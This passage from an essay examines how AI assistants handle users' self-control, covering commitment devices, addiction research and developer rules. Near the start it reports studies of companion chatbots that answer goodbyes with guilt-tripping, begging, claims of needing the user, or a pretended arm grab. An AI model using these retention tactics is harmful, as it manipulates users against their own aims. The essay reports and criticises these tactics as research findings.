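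A more personal version appears in companion apps, which offer conversations with an artificial friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six of them. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers judged 37.4% of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps to be emotionally manipulative, with a range from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, and others included begging, guilt-tripping and ignoring the goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, produced no such replies, so chatbots don't have to respond this way. The audit can't show whether anyone at the other companies intended the manipulation.

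De Freitas and colleagues then measured the effects of such replies. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. A separate group of 1,137 people read a goodbye and a reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Four of the replies show the pattern.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Further messages they sent | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
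|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| It says that it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
| It pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |

All five manipulative replies in the first experiment kept people longer than the neutral one. Curiosity statistically explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, though only six or seven seconds of it in a follow-up experiment. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the manipulative replies in general. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of these effects, so the begging reply seems to have kept people longer without making them feel guilty. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that a single short conversation may not create a strong enough bond for guilt. Someone who has talked to the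 same companion every night for a year might react differently.

The experiment was artificial in other ways. Participants were earning money and said goodbye because the instructions told them to, so most had no real need to leave. Still, in a sample of 250 conversations that continued, 75% of people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. Many seem to have stayed a little longer because walking out felt rude, which also counts against the claim that people either can't resist an open appeal to their feelings or give in to it for a bad reason.

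"One more thing" kept people longest. They rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply but were no more inclined to quit the app, so a company that monitored only complaints and cancellations could easily conclude that the line was harmless. It would be particularly bad for Ines at midnight, because it would appear just as she was doing what she had said she wanted to do.

### Tests for a designer

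Added friction should pass four tests. Together they cover most of the objections in theories of manipulation, so a designer doesn't have to decide which theory is correct.

The assistant should disclose any friction it adds. To test the friction, the designer can write an on-screen sentence explaining what the assistant is doing and why, such as "I'm waiting ten seconds because you wanted to stop at midnight." If the friction would stop working once Ines read that sentence, it depended on her not knowing. A line in the terms of service isn't enough, because she won't be thinking about it at 12:40.

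Added friction should serve one of the user's own aims. The designer should be able to point to something Ines said or set up, and describe it about as specifically as she did. A general claim such as "users value their sleep" is not enough. "One more thing" fails this test even if the companion does have something to say, because Ines was trying to leave.

Added friction should be easy to refuse. A "play now" button during the pause is enough, as long as pressing it doesn't trigger a second question or a disappointed remark. Staying and leaving should take a similar number of taps. The designer should also consider emotional pressure, because the participants who apologised to a chatbot did so even though they could all have closed the window.

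Finally, a nudge should be true, including in what it implies. "I thought your patients mattered to you" might pass the other three tests, since Ines can see it, does want to be fit for work, and can ignore it. But it implies that watching one more video shows she doesn't care about her patients, which is false. "You're at work at eight" makes the legitimate point, that she needs to be fit for work, without implying this.

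## When a user asks in advance to be held to a resolution

Suppose Ines goes further on Sunday and tells her assistant, "Don't give me videos after midnight, even if I ask." At 12:40 on Tuesday night, she asks for one. The assistant mentions what she said on Sunday, and she answers, "Ignore that." Both instructions are clear and come from her, but the assistant can't follow both.

With Sunday's instruction, she is trying to set up a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that penalizes or prevents a later lapse. It is supposed to hold even when she wants to be rid of it, unlike a ten-second pause that she can skip with a "play now" button.

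### The case for Sunday's instruction

The usual model for such a request is Ulysses. The economist Thomas Schelling begins *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980) with the passage of Homer in which Ulysses learns that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. To listen safely, he has to plug his crew's ears with wax and have them tie him up. Schelling thought it sometimes useful to see a person as conflicting selves who take turns in charge. On this view, Ines knows on Sunday roughly what she will want on Tuesday and can plan against it as she might plan against someone else.

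Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of self-binding in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. He held that people bind themselves only if they set something up in the outside world, as Ulysses did with the ropes, and that deciding more firmly does not count. This is why Ines needs the assistant. If it drops Sunday's instruction as soon as she tells it to, she has bound herself to nothing, so an assistant that always obeys the latest message can't offer her this kind of help.

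Michael Bratman defends earlier plans without assuming two selves. People make plans so that they don't have to settle everything again at each moment, and a plan that gives way whenever they feel differently doesn't spare them that. Bratman suggested that it can be rational to stick to a plan despite a temporary temptation if the person would later be glad they did and would regret giving in. That seems right about many of Ines's late nights, but it makes the authority of Sunday's instruction depend on how she will feel on Wednesday. If she would never regret a particular late night, Bratman's argument gives the assistant no reason to refuse her.

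### The case for Tuesday's instruction

Thomas Hobbes argued that nobody can be bound only to themselves, because anyone who can bind themselves can also release themselves. Ines gave the assistant permission to refuse her, so it seems she can take that permission back. Lang points out that people are allowed to revise their wills, divorce, and revoke consent, and thinks this is partly because we accept that people's values really change.

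The right to withdraw consent matters most when somebody is doing something to a person. A surgeon, for example, has to stop when the patient says stop. An assistant that doesn't fetch Ines a video isn't acting on her in that way, and she can find one herself in seconds. If it locked her phone, it would be keeping her from using something she owns, and her withdrawal of consent would count for much more.

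By Tuesday, Ines may also have learned something she didn't know on Sunday, such as that her shift has been cancelled or that she can't sleep. Ulysses already knew all he needed to about the Sirens, and nothing in their song could have made it sensible to steer for the rocks.

Ines's resolution on Sunday doesn't deserve more weight just because it came first. It's easy for her to be strict about Tuesday when she doesn't have to give anything up yet. But she also makes Tuesday's choice before she feels all its effects, because the headache comes on Wednesday, so neither day is obviously the right one from which to judge.

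The words "even if I ask" help to decide between the instructions. Ines foresaw on Sunday that she would ask, so a bare "ignore that" gives the assistant no information she hadn't allowed for, whereas "they've cancelled my shift" does. Lang proposes that an AI adviser should expect more explanation when a user's change of mind is sudden, important and poorly motivated. The user would have to show only that she has changed her mind, not that her new view is right. He also distinguishes users who say they *never* held a value, which suggests that the adviser's record is wrong, from users who say they *no longer* hold it, which suggests a real change.

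Ines can say any of these things at 12:40 whether or not they are true, and the assistant may have no way to check. It seems better for the assistant to rely on terms she agreed to on Sunday than on its own judgment of her excuses. Those terms must have limits. Lang rules out letting the adviser veto or coerce the user, and compares submitting to a dictatorial assistant to selling oneself into slavery, which John Stuart Mill thought no one could freely do.

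### Whether commitments help the people who make them

The best-known evidence is about deadlines. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) studied 99 professionals taking a course at MIT who had to write three short papers. One class had evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other class chose their own, and lost 1% of the grade for each day they were late. Choosing the last day of the course for all three papers would have given them the most freedom, but only 27% did so. The class with fixed deadlines got better grades, averaging 88.76 against 85.67. The researchers assigned whole classes, not individual students, to the two arrangements, so some other difference between the classes could account for this.

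In a second study, 60 students had three weeks to find planted errors in three dull texts. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day of delay. According to a working paper by Ariely and Wertenbroch (2001), students with weekly deadlines found 136.1 errors on average, those who set their own found 103.5, and those with only a final deadline found 69.6.

Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated the proofreading study with 124 people and did not reproduce this result. About nine in ten of those who could set binding deadlines did so, but the type of deadline had no significant effect on errors found, days late or pay. Many participants also dropped out, whereas the original study mentions no dropouts. Even those with imposed deadlines handed in only 52% of the texts.

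Hyndman and Bisin could not get the original instructions, and they moved the task online and doubled the pay. They also noticed that the original payments don't fit the stated rule. On the working paper's averages, students with only a final deadline earned $6.96 and were 12 days late, so they should have owed about $5. Ariely told them that, as far as he remembered, the problem never came up.

Deadlines can even do harm. Hyndman and Bisin describe an experiment by Burger and colleagues that offered people $95 for logging 75 hours of study in five weeks. Over 60% of those with only the final deadline succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had weekly targets. If Daniel asks his assistant to hold him to a first draft by Thursday, he gives up the chance to write it on Friday, which may be the better day.

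People often choose badly when they stake money on a commitment. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) worked with a bank in the Philippines and 913 people in low-income areas. Half of them, chosen at random, were offered an account that committed them to regular deposits. They set their own penalty for falling behind, which the bank presented as a donation to charity. Of those offered the account, 27% took it. The offer raised bank savings by an average of 429 pesos (about $10) across everyone who received it. But 55% of those who opened an account defaulted and paid between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came straight after opening, so most of those who paid had saved very little.

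John's review of other studies found that failing is common.

| Commitment | Share of adopters who followed through |
|---|---|
| Savings frozen until they reach a target amount | 10% |
| Bets on losing weight | 20% |
| Savings forfeited after a failed nicotine test | 34% |
| Regular deposits with a self-chosen penalty (John's study) | 45% |
| Money staked on never going 14 days without visiting the gym | 63% |

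Someone who misses the target may still have gained from trying. For example, a smoker who fails the test after six months might have smoked less during that time.

John's explanation is that many savers chose penalties too small to change what they did. In Ines's earlier example, with a beta of 0.6, another hour of videos is worth 6 − 0.6 × 8 = 1.2 to her at midnight. Suppose she knows she is present-biased but thinks her beta is 0.7. She then expects the hour to be worth only 6 − 0.7 × 8 = 0.4, and decides that a penalty of 0.5, felt at once, will be enough. At midnight she still prefers the videos by 0.7, so she watches them, incurs the penalty and is tired as well. A penalty of 1.5 would have stopped her, so she would never have incurred it. In John's data, people who were more aware of their own inconsistency were less likely to open the account, chose higher penalties if they did, and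 defaulted less.

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer et al., 2019) gives a reason to doubt that Ines must know herself fairly well because she asked for help. The researchers offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they went to the gym often enough over the next four weeks. The conditional payment could not earn anyone more money, but 64% chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16.

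Carrera and colleagues also offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only to people who went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. About a third accepted, and nearly half of those who chose a "more visits" contract also chose the "fewer visits" contract with the same threshold. No view of their own weaknesses could justify choosing both. The instructions underlined the difference, and participants' forecasts showed that they understood it. The researchers think some participants misjudged what the contracts were worth, or felt they ought to accept. When participants were told how often they had actually gone, and that members tend to overestimate this, demand for the "more visits" contracts fell by 8 percentage points.

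The contracts did increase gym visits. Over four weeks, the 12-visit version added about 3.5 visits among people who wanted it and about four among those who did not, so it did not work better for people who wanted it. About 35% of those who took up a contract missed the target. According to Carrera and colleagues' model, the average person who took one up was about $8 to $19 worse off, depending on the target.

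Allcott and colleagues reply that this criticism applies less to their phone limits, because participants kept resetting and using them for 12 weeks instead of accepting one unfamiliar offer. This suggests that Ines's request on a single Sunday is weak evidence that the arrangement suits her. If she confirms it after trying it for two weeks, that is much better evidence.

### What the instruction covers and how strongly it binds

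"Videos after midnight" could include a clip from her sister or instructions for resetting a boiler. The assistant should settle this on Sunday by reading back a specific version, such as "No entertainment videos from midnight to 6 a.m., but clips people send you are fine." Ruth might tell her shopping agent, "No fried chicken on weeknights, even if I tell you to." Her agent should ask whether Friday is a weeknight and whether the rule applies when her flatmate is paying. If a case is still unclear later, the agent should place the order, because refusing would enforce a rule she never made.

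The rule can be a reminder, a delay or a lock. As a reminder, the assistant could tell Ines before she chooses how many of the last 14 nights she stopped by midnight, much as Carrera and colleagues told people about their gym visits. If she has ignored her own reminders on 11 of those nights, another will probably work like John's small penalties, adding guilt without getting her to bed. A two-minute delay is worth trying next. If she has tried a delay and sat through it, a lock makes sense, where the assistant refuses until morning.

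Ruth's agent has fewer options, because she already waits for her dinner to arrive and a further delay may change nothing. It could refuse the order and offer to buy something else. It could also charge her a penalty, for instance by giving £10 of her money to charity whenever she overrides the rule, as John's savers did when they fell behind. The evidence counts against suggesting a penalty, because people often fail to keep commitments they chose themselves. If Ruth failed, she would pay for both the chicken and the donation, and feel guilty as well.

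### When it ends and what it leaves out

A commitment should expire unless the user renews it, because otherwise an old resolution could bind them long after they had stopped caring about it. Two weeks is enough for Ines, who faces the choice every night. Ruth usually orders once a week, so a month would be more informative for her. The assistant should ask about renewal when the user isn't tempted, such as on a Saturday morning for Ines or just after lunch for Ruth. It should mention how often the rule got in their way and ask whether they were glad of it.

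A lock with no exceptions can leave a user worse off than no lock at all. In an earlier example, a late night left Ines worse off by 2 if she had to work the next day, but better off by 3 if she didn't. Suppose she works four days a week and would stay up every night without a lock. A lock with no exceptions gains her 4 × 2 = 8 a week on nights before work and loses her 3 × 3 = 9 on the others, for a net loss of 1. If the lock skips nights before a day off, she keeps the whole 8.

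With her permission, the assistant could read her days off from her calendar, or she could enter them before 9 p.m. Ruth might exempt evenings when she has guests. Nobody can list every good reason in advance, so each of them could also have two passes a month that need no explanation. Ines could then use a pass at 12:40 instead of inventing an excuse that the assistant would have to judge. The passes have to be few, because with ten a month she would hardly have a commitment.

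### Taking it back

Ines could cancel the rule at any time and for any reason, but the cancellation would take effect only from the following night. The phone limits that Allcott and colleagues tested worked in much the same way.

Present bias explains why this works. At 12:40 on Tuesday, one more hour now is worth 1.2 to her. If cancelling takes effect only on Wednesday night, she values Wednesday's extra hour at −1.2, as she would when planning in the morning. The temptation she feels tonight gives her no reason to cancel tomorrow's rule. If she cancels anyway, she has probably changed her mind, and the assistant should accept that without argument.

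Ruth doesn't need a full day's notice. She is tempted when she gets home hungry, so her agent could let her cancel the rule for an evening as late as noon that day. A week's notice would be too long for either of them, because it would hold them to a rule they had calmly rejected.

People may also want to tighten a rule at a bad moment. On Thursday morning, feeling guilty, Ruth might tell her agent never to order takeaway again. The agent could apply the ban for this week and ask her on Saturday whether she still wants to make it permanent.

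If Ines wants to be able to cancel immediately, she should be able to choose that on Sunday. The assistant should then describe the rule as a strong reminder that she can override. If she never agreed to a notice period, "ignore that" should end the rule at once, because the assistant shouldn't add a new condition at midnight.

### What the assistant says when it refuses

At 12:40 the assistant might write, "You asked me not to play videos after midnight, even if you told me to later. You have one pass left, or you can end the rule starting tomorrow." The assistant reminds Ines that she set the rule and tells her how to get out of it, without asking why she is still awake or saying that she will thank it later.

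Ruth's agent has to be especially clear about what it has and hasn't done. If it leaves the chicken out of her basket without telling her, she may not find out until the food arrives. It could write, "I haven't ordered the chicken, because of your weeknight rule. I can order the noodles you like, or you can use a pass." It should not order the noodles without asking, because her rule doesn't give it permission to spend her money on something else.

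### How these arrangements go wrong

People forget what they asked for. Ruth may make her rule in January and remember it only in February, when she places an order for six friends at 7 p.m. and her agent refuses. Giving the rule an expiry date limits this problem, and so does showing it to her when she starts an order instead of when she tries to pay. The assistant can also lose an instruction between conversations. If it applies Ines's Sunday instruction on Tuesday but not in a new conversation on Thursday, she will soon learn to start a new conversation to avoid the rule.

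A real emergency is rarer but far more serious. If a visitor's baby is choking and Ines asks for a video of what to do, the assistant should help immediately, without asking for proof, even though it is after midnight and she has used her passes. If she sometimes claims an emergency to get a comedy clip, she loses an hour's sleep, which is trivial compared with being refused help for a choking baby. Ruth's agent has an easier case, because it can order almost anything other than the chicken if she needs food urgently.

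The most common failure is that Ines opens another app. The lock then irritates her without saving her any sleep, and the other app may play the next video automatically. The assistant should not follow her to the other app or block it, since she agreed only that the assistant would not supply the videos itself. At the end of the two weeks, it can ask whether she went elsewhere. If she did most nights, she could set a limit on the phone itself, which would cover every app she names, or she could drop the rule. Ruth can bypass her agent just as easily by phoning the restaurant.

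## Where a harmless vice becomes a compulsion

If Ruth gets round her rule by phoning the restaurant, she has probably just had a lapse. But someone who gets round every limit they set, month after month, while the habit does them more and more harm, may have a compulsion, which neither their judgment nor ordinary incentives can do much to stop. Researchers disagree about what causes compulsions. Most of their work is about drugs, so a developer has to be careful about applying it to games or videos.

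### Whether any desire is irresistible

The most familiar account describes a compulsion as a desire too strong to resist. William James quoted an alcoholic who said he would cross a room in front of a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. In *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, Holton and Berridge (2014) reply that people with addictions would actually go round the cannon or wait for a lull, much as smokers on a plane wait until it lands to smoke.

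Gary Watson questioned in 1999 whether the idea of an irresistible desire makes sense. Pickard (2024) sets out his argument in *Craving for drugs*. If you try your hardest to move a slab of stone and fail, that shows you can't move it. To show that you can't resist a desire, you would have to try your hardest to resist it, and nobody can do that, because part of them wants to give in. Watson suggested calling a desire compulsive if it is so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect even a strong-willed person to resist it. Holton (2009) points out in *Addiction II* that this makes the line between compulsion and weakness a judgment about what we can fairly expect of people.

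Holton's notes also credit Watson with the idea that addiction works by influencing people's thoughts, not by controlling their movements. Daniel isn't physically forced to play his game, but he may find himself thinking that the essay will go better after one more match.

Pickard tests irresistibility by asking whether drug use continues no matter what else is available. A famous 1985 experiment seemed to show that it does. Rats living alone could press a lever for unlimited cocaine. They went without food and water, and 90% died within three weeks. But when Serge Ahmed gave rats a second lever that delivered sweetened water, 90% chose the water, including rats with a long history of heavy use and signs of withdrawal. When Marco Venniro and colleagues instead offered time with another rat, nearly all chose the other rat. They went back to the drug only if the experimenters punished the social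 choice with a strong enough shock or delayed it considerably.

People with addictions also respond to incentives. Pickard describes contingency management as highly effective. In this treatment, people receive vouchers, small prizes or even a job for staying off drugs. Holton and Berridge note that pilots and anaesthetists who must pass random drug tests to keep their jobs are remarkably good at giving up drugs, though they have unusually good careers to lose.

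Pickard accepts that a person may be able to resist a desire at any given moment and still eventually give in, and borrows an explanation from Chandra Sripada. Self-control requires a person to notice an urge, attend to it and reason about it, and any of these steps sometimes fails. Suppose someone has ten urges a day and an independent 99% chance of resisting each one. The chance of getting through 30 days without a lapse is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, even though no single urge is hard to resist.

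A chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy and Science of Addiction* points out that if "compulsive" means only "hard to resist" rather than "irresistible", compulsion no longer explains why people carry on when a habit harms their health or families.

### Choices that look reasonable one at a time

Gene Heyman thinks people with addictions are making choices, but bad ones. As Holton and Berridge describe his view, people with addictions compare only the options in front of them and overlook how using now will lower their well-being later.

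An invented example shows how this could happen to Daniel. Let *n* be the number of nights he played in the past week. A night of gaming is worth 10 − *n* to him, because the games get stale and the rest of his life suffers. A night doing anything else is worth 8 − *n*. Gaming is therefore always better tonight by 2, whatever *n* is. But if he plays every night, each night is worth only 10 − 7 = 3, compared with 8 if he never plays. He can end up playing every night even if he isn't present-biased, as long as he compares single nights when he should be comparing weeks.

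Heyman's main evidence comes from surveys of the general population, which suggest that most people with addictions recover by their mid-thirties, often with little help. He argues that most of those who don't recover have other psychiatric illnesses. Clinics treat the people who haven't recovered, so their patients may not be typical of people with addictions.

Holton and Berridge think this account fails to explain relapse. Someone who has been through withdrawal is much more likely to take the drug than someone who never has, and a cue they associate with the drug usually triggers the relapse. On this account, they should be the least likely person to start again, because they know how bad addiction is and no longer have withdrawal to fear.

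### Wanting something without liking it

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed an explanation in 1993. Many drugs increase dopamine activity in the brain's mesolimbic system. On their theory, heavy use can make this system oversensitive to anything the user associates with the drug, so that these cues draw the user's attention and trigger intense craving. The craving can grow even as the pleasure shrinks, so that, in Holton's summary, the user needs more of the drug for the same pleasure but less of it for the same desire.

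Researchers used to think that this system produced pleasure. Holton and Berridge summarise several findings against that:

- Rats with suppressed dopamine still show pleasure at sweet tastes.
- People with Parkinson's disease, which suppresses the dopamine system, give sugar normal ratings for pleasantness.
- Raising dopamine doesn't increase signs of pleasure in rats or people's own ratings of it.

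Dopamine seems to be responsible for wanting, and people can want a drug without liking it or expecting to like it. Holton and Berridge add that such a craving leads fairly directly to action, without being weighed against the person's other desires, unless the person resists it. Resisting takes effort but is often possible.

It is unclear how much of this applies to Ines. In *Wer den Social-Media-Konsum einschränken will, braucht einen Ersatz* (Blome, 2026), Pickard tells the German newspaper *Die Zeit* that social media exploits a brain that is working normally. No drug enters the body to damage it directly. If Ines presses play without enjoying the videos, sensitised dopamine might be the reason, but she might also just be tired and too comfortable to get up.

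### What the habit does for the person

Pickard thinks addiction has different causes in different people. In *Craving for drugs*, she calls some cravings cue-induced and explains them as Robinson and Berridge do. She calls others goal-focused, because the drug does something for the person, such as relieving distress, and others attachment-based, because the drug means something to the person.

In *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, Pickard (2026) adds that some people keep using drugs partly because being an addict has become their identity. If they quit, they would be unsure who they were, and people tend to do what they think members of their group do. She cites an informal study by the psychologist Robert West, who asked long-term smokers who had quit that week whether they were smokers or ex-smokers. Half said ex-smokers, and half of those were still not smoking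 six months later. Everyone who had said "smoker" was smoking again. The people who called themselves ex-smokers may have been more determined to begin with, so the study doesn't show that the label helped them, but Pickard reports that larger studies also link a non-addict identity with staying abstinent.

She told Blome that the opposite of addiction is a relationship with a drug that fits a person's values and makes their life better. Both parts of this test matter for Ruth, because if guilt from diet culture has shaped her values, eating chicken could conflict with them and still do her no harm.

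The accounts make different predictions about incentives.

| Account | Why the person carries on | What incentives should do |
|---|---|---|
| Irresistible desire | They can't do otherwise | Nothing |
| Disordered choice (Heyman) | They compare single occasions and miss the overall cost | Work much as they do for other choices, especially if the overall cost is plain |
| Sensitised wanting (Robinson and Berridge) | Cues set off craving, with or without pleasure | Work if they are large and clear, but leave the person vulnerable to cues |
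| Several causes (Pickard) | The habit relieves, means or replaces something | Work best if they offer what the habit was providing |

The evidence is strongly against the first account, but it helps much less in choosing among the others, because they all allow incentives to work. Responding to incentives also doesn't show that someone is fine. A person who stops only when they are about to lose their career is in a much worse state than one who stops when a friend calls. An assistant should consider how large an incentive it takes to interrupt the habit, and whether the effect lasts.

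### What counts as a disorder

Gaming is one of the few everyday habits with a diagnosis of its own. The World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases*, in its 11th revision (ICD-11), defines gaming disorder as a persistent or recurrent pattern of gaming, online or offline, with all of these features:

- **Impaired control** over gaming, for example over when it starts and stops, how often and how long it goes on, how intense it is, and in what circumstances it happens.
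- **Increasing priority** for gaming, to the extent that it comes before other interests and daily activities.
- **Continuation or escalation** despite negative consequences.

The pattern must also cause marked distress or significant impairment in personal, family, social, educational, occupational or other important areas of life. It may be continuous or episodic. It must normally have been present for at least 12 months, but clinicians can diagnose it sooner if the person meets every other requirement and the symptoms are severe. The criteria don't include a number of hours.

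Neither ICD-11 nor the American manual, DSM-5-TR, has such a diagnosis for watching short videos, using social media, putting off essays, ordering takeaways or talking to chatbots. DSM-5-TR lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. People with these habits may still have a recognised condition that contributes to them, such as depression, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or binge-eating disorder.

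### People who think they are addicted

Many more people call themselves addicted than show symptoms. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) reports a survey by Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood of 380 American adults who used Instagram. Of these, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, and 5% substantially agreed, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. So at most about one in nine of those who thought they were addicted had such symptoms.

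News coverage may be partly responsible. Anderson and Wood found 4,383 articles from American news outlets over three years that used the phrase "social media addiction", and 50 that used "social media habit".

They then tested the label's effect on 824 other Instagram users. One group reflected on their own addiction to the app before answering questions about their use, and the other went straight to the questions. The first group felt less in control, and blamed both themselves and Instagram more. The experiment measured feelings, so it doesn't show whether the label makes people scroll for longer. But if Ines concludes that she can't help it, she may stop trying. Pickard's argument about identity is another reason to worry about this.

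Critics of the word "addiction" also object to how researchers measure it. *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* describes six criteria proposed by Mark Griffiths, which include using social media to change one's mood, being preoccupied with it, and needing more of it to get the same effect (tolerance). Someone who has just fallen in love with chess could easily meet those three. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychologist Natalia Martín-María warns that addiction treatments may not work for the many people who have only a habit. She recommends simpler measures, such as turning off notifications or putting the phone out of sight.

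Others think this underrates the harm. In the same article, Esther Rincón, a researcher in digital psychology, says that clinicians can't diagnose social media addiction because the manuals don't include it, yet they see very serious cases, including children who fail at school. Patients usually come in for anxiety, depression or a drug problem rather than an addiction to Instagram, and the compulsive use emerges later. Martín-María also points out that the survey participants were 44 on average, while teenagers and young adults use these apps most.

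Both sides could be right, because clinicians see the worst cases and a survey of adults includes few of them. But even 2% of a million users is 20,000 people. The harm also extends beyond addiction, since Allcott and colleagues attribute 31% of people's use of social media and similar apps to ordinary problems of self-control. An assistant should therefore neither treat "I'm so addicted to this" as a description of symptoms nor assume that nobody who says it needs help.

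### What compulsion changes for an assistant

A user's request is weaker evidence of what they want if they have a compulsion. If Daniel's desire to play no longer depends on enjoying it, his asking for help with a game at two in the morning shows only that he felt the desire. On Heyman's account, it shows that playing looks better to him tonight than the alternatives. The request is still useful evidence, because Daniel may be playing to relieve panic that he would still have without the game.

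The possible harm is also no longer small. Failing a degree is much harder to undo than a tired Wednesday, so the assistant can raise the subject on fairly weak evidence. Suppose there is a one in nine chance that Daniel has a serious problem. If asking would bring him a benefit *B* in that case and an annoyance *c* otherwise, it is worth asking when *B* is more than 8*c*. That condition is easy to meet if the question might get him help before he fails the year, though it would be hard to meet if the worst outcome were a late night.

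Light friction may do less, since a ten-second pause is unlikely to stop someone who has deleted a game three times and reinstalled it each time. The experiments with rats and the success of contingency management suggest that a competing reward is more promising. Pickard told Blome that people who want to cut down on social media need a replacement that feels equally meaningful and is within reach. The rats turned to the drug when company came too late, so a friend who is free on Saturday may not compete well with a game that is available now. An assistant could help Daniel arrange to meet someone tonight, and it can stop supplying cues, such as alerts about new matches.

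An earlier request for limits should also count for more when the habit is a compulsion. One reason to let Ines cancel her midnight rule was that she might have learned something since Sunday. New knowledge is less likely to explain a change of mind when the person has a craving that persists whatever they know. A lock also spares Daniel from resisting each urge separately, and Sripada's account implies that he will then make fewer mistakes. If he asks for a week's notice before he can cancel a rule, his assistant has more reason to agree than it would with Ruth.

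All this strengthens the case for limits the user has asked for, but it doesn't authorise the assistant to impose its own. Zheng and Choe argue that help is most likely to be welcome when people want to stop and can't do so alone, and that interrupting someone who could stop unaided risks reactance. They also note that a high score on a phone addiction questionnaire doesn't mean that all of a person's phone use is a problem. Even if Daniel's gaming is compulsive, Saturday's game with his cousin may be good for him.

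### Signs in a conversation

An assistant sees only what users tell it or do in front of it, but some of that can suggest a compulsion:

- They have made several real attempts to stop, with tools or other people's help, and each has failed quickly.
- Things that used to interrupt the habit, such as friends, deadlines or money, no longer do.
- They mention serious losses, for example failed courses, debts or a relationship, and carry on.
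- They hide the habit from people close to them.
- They do it more but enjoy it less.
- They become restless, irritable or low when they can't do it.

Several of these signs lasting for months are a better reason for concern than one on its own, which means little. Long hours mean even less, because a person can play for 30 hours a week and be perfectly happy.

In the first of two versions of Daniel's case, he plays on four evenings a week, calls himself an addict and has an essay due on Friday. He logged off early last week when his sister visited, and he handed in every essay last term, two of them late. This Daniel is procrastinating, and his assistant can treat his request much as it would treat Ines's.

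In the other version, Daniel has played until about four most nights for 14 months. He has failed two modules, stopped playing football and told his parents that he still goes to lectures. He has deleted the game three times. The friends he used to play with have moved on, and he says it isn't fun any more. At two in the morning, with an essay due at noon, he asks how to beat a particular level.

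His assistant could answer the question and then say, "You've told me you've deleted this game three times and that it isn't fun anymore. Would you like help with that, or with tomorrow's deadline?" If he wants help, it could help him write to his tutor and find the university's counselling service or a doctor. The next afternoon, it could offer to set up a limit on the game. If he says no, it should drop the subject for the night, but may raise it again when he is rested, or sooner if things get worse. If he mentions wanting to die, that takes priority over everything else.

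The assistant should not tell him that he has gaming disorder, even though this account of him comes close to the criteria. He may be gaming because he is depressed, or he may have dreaded his course long before he bought the game. A clinician can ask about this, but an assistant knows only what he has told it in some late-night conversations. It also shouldn't assure him that he doesn't have a disorder, or explain his behaviour by saying that dopamine has hijacked his brain. It can say that the pattern he describes sounds as if it is hurting him, and that a professional could help him work out why.

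### When the habit is the assistant

Ines might keep her rule about videos but talk to her assistant until two instead. If she wants to stop and repeatedly can't, the same considerations apply, but the habit is now talking to the assistant. Its developer may also gain from her staying. The makers of the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested in 2025 presumably gain in this way when their chatbots try to delay a user's goodbye.

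Her satisfaction wouldn't show whether the conversations were doing her good. *Confiding in AI* (2026), an undergraduate thesis from Princeton, analysed 36,027 messages from a 21-day trial with 52 users of the companion app Replika. How much users liked the chatbot did not correlate with their well-being, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest link. Those who liked it more tended to describe it as closer to them, but also expressed more distress and repetitive negative thinking. The thesis did not directly measure compulsive use.

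Existing safeguards are better suited to emergencies than to a slow decline. The thesis also checked 32 of the chatbot's replies, from days when users disclosed a crisis, against OpenAI's published rules for its models. This check reliably caught bad replies to a crisis but often missed bad replies to milder distress that could build towards one. Anthropic reports a similar difficulty with longer exchanges about suicide and self-harm. Its 2025 model Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. Compulsive use is probably even harder to notice, because each night's conversation can be harmless on its own.

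If Ines has asked for a midnight limit on videos, her assistant could ask her one afternoon whether she wants the limit to cover conversation too. Cutting her off without warning could be cruel if she has nobody else to talk to at that hour. Pickard told Blome that phones offer a kind of pseudo-connection where people lack real opportunities to be together. If that is why Ines stays up, finding a colleague who is also awake after a late shift would help her more than a blank screen at midnight.

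## What developers and lawmakers now ask of assistants

Developers have written rules about users' long-term interests, and some lawmakers now require chatbots to show reminders. Both were mainly concerned with other problems, such as flattery, dependence on chatbots and suicide, so their rules only partly cover users who ask for something they have said they want less of.

### What the developers have written

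Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it to train them. When responding to a request, Claude should consider the user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. Autonomy includes the user's right to make decisions about their own life. Wellbeing means long-term flourishing, which Claude should care about without being paternalistic or dishonest.

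When Ruth orders the usual, her immediate desire and her autonomy both favour placing the order. Her remark about weeknights may reveal a final goal, and it has some bearing on her wellbeing. Anthropic gives no formula for weighing these against each other. If a legal activity endangers only the user, it wants Claude generally to lean towards autonomy. This suggests that the assistant should order Ruth's chicken, though it doesn't rule out the assistant commenting on the choice.

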